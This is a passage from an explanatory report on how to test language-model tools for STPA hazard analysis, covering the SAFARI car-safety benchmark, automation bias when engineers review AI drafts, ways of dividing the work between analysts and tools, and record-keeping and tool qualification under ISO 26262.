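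*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in a 2024 test by Charalampidou and colleagues, about half of ChatGPT-4's UCAs needed correction by experts. "Needed correction" could mean anything from a missing hazard number to a false claim about the system, and those take very different amounts of work to fix. This result, like those of other rating studies, gives no information about the UCAs that ChatGPT left out.

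Siddique lists this result with others that are not directly comparable. In a test of four language models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. In the water-heater study, 64% of ChatGPT's answers were at least partly useful, which is a far easier standard to meet. Comparing such percentages requires knowing what the raters counted as a success.

ChatGPT has changed so much since these tests that their scores are no longer a guide to its current performance. The tests are still useful as examples of how to design an evaluation and what to avoid.

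### SAFARI: industrial cases from the car industry

The closest large test is more recent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a benchmark from 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects. The engineers were following ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers describe what a malfunction could lead to and rate three things:

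- severity: how badly it could injure people;
- exposure: how often the car is in the situation where it would be dangerous;
- controllability: how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

Every case in SAFARI concerns the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. The cases differ in the driving situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and who else is nearby. The task therefore differs from identifying UCAs.

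| | SAFARI | Identifying UCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Given at the start | A malfunction and a driving situation | A control action |
| To be found | The consequences, the people at risk and the risk ratings | The contexts in which giving or withholding the command is unsafe |
| Reference answers | One for each case | Any number for each cell, including none |

SAFARI gives the model the context, which an STPA analyst has to find, and it never tests whether a model notices that failing to give a command can be dangerous. A good score would show that a model can work out the consequences of a danger someone else has identified.

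Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the answers, and a senior engineer resolved the rest. This is a much more careful reference than one expert could provide. But the reviewers checked existing answers, which makes agreement easier than if each had written their own analysis.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written answers by comparing them with the engineers' text. The researchers compared its scores for 180 of the outputs with experts' ratings and found strong correlations, from 0.81 to 0.95 on one common measure. Qwen3.6-Max therefore ranked answers in much the same order as the experts, but its scores may still have differed from theirs, because scores that were always one point lower would correlate perfectly with the experts' ratings.

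Such a judge also needs a reference. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, GPT-4o judged which of 21 themes appeared in several analyses, without an expert's answer to compare them with. It found all 21 themes in one analysis and five in another, while a keyword search found 13 and 12 respectively. Overall agreement between GPT-4o and the keyword search was 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

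Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but are weak at assessing risk. Their results support the second claim well. The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall for each level and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving any case with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity. These rules outperformed 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on severity and 13 on controllability.

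The first part of the conclusion is less convincing. Models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the hazardous event occurs was 0.200 out of 1. The researchers explain that models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a slippery road or poor visibility. If models tend to leave out context even when they have it, they may also do poorly at identifying UCAs, which depend on context.

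However, the engineers' reference text may account for part of that low score. In one example of an omission, their text has the car going downhill, while the model's text has it on a straight urban road. The scenario printed with the example doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have been marked down for omitting a fact it wasn't given. For a fair comparison, the tool and the experts need the same information.

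SAFARI also shows why scoring should account for severity as well as the percentage of correct answers. The researchers gave each model the same task twice, once with three examples and once with an added instruction to reason in writing before answering. The written reasoning raised the share of correct safety levels for at least six of the nine models. For one version of Qwen3.5, it rose from 24% to 53%. But across all nine models, written reasoning also raised the share of level A to C cases wrongly marked as QM, from 15% to 41%. Many of the cases are QM, so a model that chooses QM more often gets more answers right while dismissing more real dangers.

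### What can distort the result

The two analyses that Qi's team used were public, like the Handbook's wheel brake analysis, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data. SAFARI began with industrial records, which are less likely to be in training data, but its data has since been released and later models may train on it. Using unpublished systems is the best way to avoid testing a model on analyses it was trained on. If testers have to use a public system, they can change its design in ways that create new UCAs and remove old ones, then check whether the tool's output changes accordingly.

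Scoring a tool against one expert's analysis measures how closely the tool matches that expert. People reproduce even their own analyses only moderately well, so a tool with a recall of 60% might match the expert as closely as a colleague would. Scoring a second human team against the same reference would test this. If that team also reaches 60%, the tool's score looks respectable, but if it reaches 90%, the tool matches the expert much less closely than other people do.

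Raters who know that software wrote a UCA may judge it more harshly, or may be too impressed by its fluent wording. To reduce this bias, testers can mix the tool's UCAs with the experts' and hide where each came from. They should also put every UCA in the same five-part format, because a language model's style is often easy to recognise.

A tool's results also depend on whether it is given the control structure. In the experiments with electricity demand, Qi's team took the diagrams from the published analysis, so ChatGPT didn't have to find the controllers and commands itself. This is a sensible way to isolate the third step of STPA, but it can make a tool look better than it would be in use. If a tool working alone finds 80% of the commands, and then 75% of the UCAs for those commands, its overall recall is about 60%, assuming the UCAs are spread evenly across commands.

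Few tests report how long experts took to review the output. Qi's team rated the time required for the three approaches as low, middle and high, without giving hours. If reviewers needed five minutes for each of the 60 proposals in the worked example, they would spend five hours and gain 12 UCAs that the reference lacked, or one every 25 minutes. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on how many new UCAs they would have found in five hours without the tool.

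### Is there a right answer to test against?

Siddique argues that safety analysis can't have benchmarks like those for programming, where a test either passes or fails. One reason is that the right answer depends on the setting. An unexpected robot arm movement is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell, but could be critical in the home of someone with dementia who doesn't react to warnings. Another is that nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis has found every danger. Siddique also says that experts can legitimately disagree, and expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system.

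Dependence on setting is less of a problem for UCAs than for severity ratings, because a UCA states its context. For example, "moves the arm when a person is within reach" can be valid in more than one setting. Testers can also specify the setting before the analysis starts.

Experts can organise their analyses differently and still identify the same dangers. Five fault trees, for example, may have different shapes but contain the same causes. When experts disagree about whether a UCA is valid, a panel can discuss it and vote. If the panel stays divided, the testers can label that UCA "disputed" and calculate the tool's scores with and without it. A tool hasn't passed the test if it scores well only when every disputed UCA is decided in its favour.

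Incompleteness is the strongest of the three objections, because it prevents any test from measuring recall against all the dangers in a system. Siddique's own mathematical model defines the quality of an analysis as the share of "the complete set of safety-critical issues" that it finds. This requires such a set to exist, even if nobody can list it. Testers can still measure how much of a known subset a tool finds.

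One way to test a tool is to plant dangers in the system description. For example, engineers could add a towing mode to the description of an emergency-braking system and mention in a different chapter that hard braking on ice makes a trailer swing sideways. A good tool would connect the two facts and propose the UCA "the controller commands full braking when the car is towing a trailer on ice". The testers know the danger is there because they planted it, but they can plant only dangers they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than real ones.

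Testers can also give the tool a design as it was before an accident and see whether it identifies the UCA involved. Thomas and colleagues did something similar with people in the NRC workshops. If the tool is a language model, the accident has to be unpublished or more recent than the model's training data. The Mars Polar Lander would be useless as a test because any large model's training data includes accounts of how it was lost.

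Siddique's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a single score or a ranking of tools, but less of a reason to avoid testing them. A tool that misses half of the planted dangers has failed, no matter what the complete list would contain.

### A minimum protocol

A company or research group could run a useful test with the following steps. The numbers are suggestions for keeping the cost reasonable.

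1. Choose at least three systems whose analyses are unpublished, including one with a learned controller. Plant several dangers in each description.
2. Have two teams of analysts work separately on each system, with the same documents as the tool, and record their hours. They must finish before they see the tool's output.
3. Fix the version of the tool and its instructions, then run it at least three times on each system. Do this once with a control structure that the experts have checked and once with the tool drawing its own.
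4. Put all the UCAs in the same format and hide their sources. Have three experts who wrote none of them merge the duplicates, decide which are valid, and mark separately whether each is well formed.
5. Calculate precision and recall for the tool and for each human team in the same way, against both the first team's analysis and the combined list. Publish the rule for matching UCAs.
6. Report the missed UCAs by loss, and list every missed UCA that could kill someone. Also report how many planted dangers the tool found, how many cells it filled that the experts had agreed should be empty, and how much the results changed between runs.
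7. Record how long experts spend reviewing the tool's output. Give another team the same number of hours without the tool, and compare how many valid new UCAs each approach adds.

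## Dividing the work between analyst and tool

A tool can do well in such a test and still make a team's analysis worse. Suppose a system has 100 UCAs, of which an analyst working alone would find 85 and a tool would find 65. If the analyst reads the tool's list and then searches for the rest as thoroughly as usual, the two should find about 95. But an analyst who starts from a table that looks complete may spend most of the time checking it. If the analyst then finds only three of the 35 UCAs that the tool missed, the final table has 68, which is 17 fewer than the analyst would have found alone.

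The percentages come from an example by Siddique, whose theory of the "competence shadow" (March 2026) describes how a draft can narrow what its readers look for.

### How a draft could narrow the search

In one of Siddique's examples, a robot cares for elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics texts might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit the possibility that a resident with dementia misunderstands the robot. A reviewer who follows the list's categories may overlook that possibility too.

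This is the first of four mechanisms in the theory. Each has a number for how much of the reviewer's ability to find new dangers remains.

| Mechanism | What happens | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of danger harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | The reviewer spends 70% of the effort on checking the draft | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | The reviewer drops some new dangers because the tool didn't list them | 0.7 |
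| Time | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule by 40% | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four numbers to get about 0.10. The reviewer's chance of finding a UCA that the tool missed therefore falls from 85% to about 8.6%, or three out of 35.

Siddique chose all four numbers as plausible illustrations, says nobody has measured them in safety work, and calls for controlled studies. No published experiment appears to have tested the theory on STPA teams. The attention figure matters most because it alone lowers the expected result from 89% to 72%. It also rests on the assumption that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as much. People usually find more than that early in a search, although here the tool has probably already found the easy items.

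### Four arrangements

Siddique compares four ways of combining people and a tool. In the formulas, *h* is the chance that an analyst working alone finds a given danger (0.85), and *a* is the same chance for the tool (0.65).

- *Tool first*: the tool writes a draft and a person reviews it. The expected share of dangers found is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.10 × *h* = 68%.
- *Independent, then merged*: the analysts and the tool work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them. With *k* analysts, the share is 1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)^*k*(1 − *a*). The term *ρs* represents dangers that everyone misses because of shared blind spots. With three analysts, *ρ* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4, the result is 88%.
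- *Clerical tool*: people do all the safety reasoning, and the tool handles formatting and cross-references. The share is *h*(1 − *εδ*), where *ε* is the chance that a supposedly clerical task affects the reasoning and *δ* is the share of dangers it then affects. With 3% and 50%, the result is 84%.
- *Analyst first*: the analyst finishes an analysis, then gives it to the tool and requests whatever is missing. The share is *h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *a*. Here *c* is the share of the tool's valid suggestions that the analyst accepts (0.7), and *r* is how far seeing the analyst's work limits the tool (0.3). The result is 90%.

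Siddique calls these formulas performance bounds, but they give expected results, not guaranteed limits. They also measure only how many dangers the team finds, so a tool that adds 100 false UCAs does not lower the result.

If the tool is good enough, having it go first finds at least as many unsafe control actions as the analyst would find alone. For an analyst who finds 85% alone, the paper gives a threshold of 74% for the tool, but its own formula gives 84%. A tool that finds 65% would also be good enough if the reviewer kept about two-thirds of their usual ability to find what the tool missed.

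The published comparison isn't quite fair. It compares one reviewer in the tool-first arrangement with three analysts in the independent one, and it cuts the hours only for the tool-first arrangement, although according to the paper managers may cut them in the others too. The last two columns below apply the same formulas with one analyst in every arrangement. They keep the paper's assumption that an analyst with 60% of the hours has 60% of the ability, which is probably too harsh.

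| Arrangement | Published figure | One analyst, full hours | One analyst, 60% of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent, then merged | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Clerical tool | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Analyst first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

On these assumptions, having the analyst work before the tool is 20 points better than the reverse order when the team has its full hours, but this advantage disappears if the team loses 40% of its time.

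The 84% figure for independent work with one analyst can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the analyst found and so can't fall below the 85% for an unaided analyst. The formula deducts 12 points for shared blind spots but makes no such deduction from the unaided analyst's score. The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating percentages.

### What happens when people review drafts

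The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice (for example, by accepting a false UCA), from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag.

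The closest experiment to a UCA review is one on code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them, some starting from a GPT-4 review and some from scratch. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone.

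If the developers had searched as well as usual for what GPT-4 missed, they should have found about 71%. Under Siddique's formula, the results imply that they kept about 28% of that ability, compared with the 17% assumed in the theory before any cut in hours. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with a median, and the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. Starting from the draft did no harm here, because developers working alone weren't much better than GPT-4.

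Developers given an automated draft review kept 89% of its points on average and mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. Across all reviews, their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without a draft. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing developers the automated review only after they have finished their own.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a study in which 20 physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) adds that they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That counts against the idea that omissions are especially hard for people to notice, though a reply to one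 patient is much shorter than a UCA table.

A second language model is a poor substitute for a person when checking an analysis for gaps. *One note in three* (2026) reports how well models could tell faulty medical notes from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when something had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

Experience seems to protect only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested mammogram ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

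### Does the order matter?

A randomised trial found no clear benefit from having people answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases to solve with a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

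This is consistent with the theory, because GPT-4 alone scored higher than clinicians with conventional resources. When the tool is better than the person, starting from its draft does little harm. The task also had a set number of answers, so clinicians didn't have to decide when to stop looking. An analyst searching for UCAs has to decide this, and may know much more than the tool about an unusual system.

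In the trial, GPT-4's analysis also seemed to follow the clinician's answers, although the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The models' lists of possible diagnoses had at least three in common with an expert's list in 65.8% of runs when the models had not seen the expert's list, and in 93.5% when they had. After seeing a clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

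A team can keep the analysts and the tool from influencing each other. The tool generates its UCAs from the control structure without seeing the analysts' table, and nobody opens the tool's results until the analysts have finished. The team can then run the tool again on the merged table to look for remaining gaps.

Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a model-written report before a consultation with those of doctors who hadn't, and found no detectable difference. A safety team that knows its system well might be similarly hard to sway, but this hasn't been tested.

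### The case for starting with a draft

A draft might still leave analysts more time for difficult contexts. Suppose a tool drafts the table of 240 cells, which would take a team about 40 hours by hand. If the team checks each cell in three minutes, checking takes 12 hours and leaves 28 for those contexts. The team would then have 70% of its time for new dangers, compared with the 30% that Siddique assumes.

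The argument depends on the team keeping its 40 hours. If managers cut them to 24, the team has only 12 hours for new contexts. It also depends on quick checking, and the evidence for that is discouraging. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a draft review that listed every planted fault. They averaged 57 minutes per review, against 42 for developers without a draft. The difference was not statistically significant, but the drafts did not appear to save time.

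Analysts and tools also catch more problems when they work separately. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many code changes as human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the issues they had raised. The researchers suggest using ChatGPT as an extra check, not to save time. A newer model's findings could overlap more with the reviewers', but a tool that finds different problems from the analysts is most useful when the analysts still do their own search.

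The case for starting with a draft is therefore strongest where a person can check the draft at a glance, as with an empty table that has the right rows and columns. A filled table usually takes longer to check.

### Allocating the UCA work

The table gives one reasonable division of the third step, along with the control structure it depends on.

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the control structure | A named engineer | Each missing command removes four cells |
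| List the cells | Ordinary code | The task follows a fixed rule |
| Find contexts | Analysts first, then the tool's separate list | Analysts search before a draft can influence them |
| Decide whether a hazard follows | A named engineer | The answer can depend on details of the design |
| Mark a cell as not applicable | A named engineer | A wrong decision ends work on the cell |
| Check links and vague words | The tool | A person can verify each result quickly |
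| Merge duplicates | The tool suggests, an engineer approves | Similar sentences can describe different dangers |

The last two rows show how easily clerical work can turn into safety reasoning. Flagging the word "inappropriately" is clerical, but shortening "during a normal takeoff" to "during takeoff" wrongly extends the constraint to rejected takeoffs. In Siddique's clerical arrangement, raising the chance of such a mistake from 3% to 15% lowers the result from 84% to about 79%. The tool should therefore flag wording and leave any rewording to an analyst.

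A person needs to decide whether a cell is not applicable, because nobody has a reason to return to the cell after it is marked. A false UCA is reviewed again when someone writes a constraint for it. If the tool treats the autobrake's brake command as momentary and marks its duration cell as not applicable, the team loses both duration UCAs.

An analyst can still use the tool to challenge a person's decision. Raeisdanaei and colleagues mention that engineers already use language models to write counter-arguments to assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. An analyst could likewise ask a model for a situation in which an empty cell would contain a UCA. A single counterexample is usually quick to check, so a weak one wastes little time.

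If the tool is unsure and leaves a cell blank with a message such as "no proposal, analyst must decide", the message could still affect the analyst. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar idea with clinicians, replacing inaccurate AI predictions with a message that the AI deferred to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of cases the clinicians missed. Doing the manual search first avoids this problem.

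### What a reviewer needs in the record

A table that analysts worked out themselves can look identical to one they copied from a tool. Siddique recommends that independent assessors ask which arrangement the team used for each activity, whether evidence shows the tool is good enough for it, and where each safety claim came from. They can answer these questions only if the team kept records as it worked. Records also help with the NRC staff's concern about judging analysts' competence, because they show who made each decision and why.

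For each run, the team should save the versions of the tool and the model, the model's settings, the system description, and the full text of every prompt and answer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that logs much of this automatically, but by default it stores only a hash of each prompt and answer, which is a short code calculated from the text. Hashes can show that someone changed the text, but they don't reveal the text itself. This protects confidential designs, but a reviewer needs the full text to judge whether a prompt was misleading. Saving the answers also matters because a provider may withdraw the model, which makes it impossible to repeat the run.

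Each UCA needs its own entry as well. This invented example records a rejected proposal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed UCA | The crew switches off the brake control unit for too long |
| Source | Tool only, second run |
| When the analysts saw it | After finishing their own table |
| Decision | Rejected, with the engineer's name and the date |
| Reason | Switching off is momentary, and the table already covers this danger under a late power-on command |

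The team should give written reasons for accepting proposals as well as for rejecting them. If only rejections require a reason, the easiest way to finish the table is to accept everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

A reviewer can learn a lot from simple counts. If the engineer accepted 200 proposals in an hour, nobody considered them carefully. If the analysts alone found almost none of the UCAs in the final table, they may have stopped searching, or the tool may be very good. If they saved their own table before seeing the tool's output, the reviewer can use it to tell which.

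### What tool qualification covers

Functional-safety standards already have rules for software tools. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers consider whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related design or fail to detect one, and how likely someone is to prevent or notice the malfunction. The two answers determine how much evidence they need before relying on the tool, such as test results or a review of its development. Part 3 of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also has requirements for tools.

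Testing works well for the program that lists the cells, because engineers can specify the correct output and repeat the tests for each new version. It works less well for a language model that proposes contexts, because nobody has a complete list of correct answers. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also change it after the tests.

Siddique's main objection is that the standards treat a tool's output as correct or incorrect and then call for an assessment of whether people can catch the errors. A plausible list that omits one UCA may not count as a malfunction, but it can make reviewers less likely to find the missing UCA. Siddique therefore wants standards to require qualification of the whole workflow, including who sees what and when. The same criticism applies to a 2026 committee draft, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which has an annex on AI-based software tools.

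Existing rules may cover part of this. A team could count a missed UCA as a tool error under ISO 26262 and then estimate how likely its reviewers are to notice it. The team would have to base that estimate on people who had read the tool's draft, because analysts working without one may search more widely. In the code-review experiment, developers noticed few of the faults that the draft had missed, so having an engineer check the output is weak evidence that a team will catch a tool's omissions.
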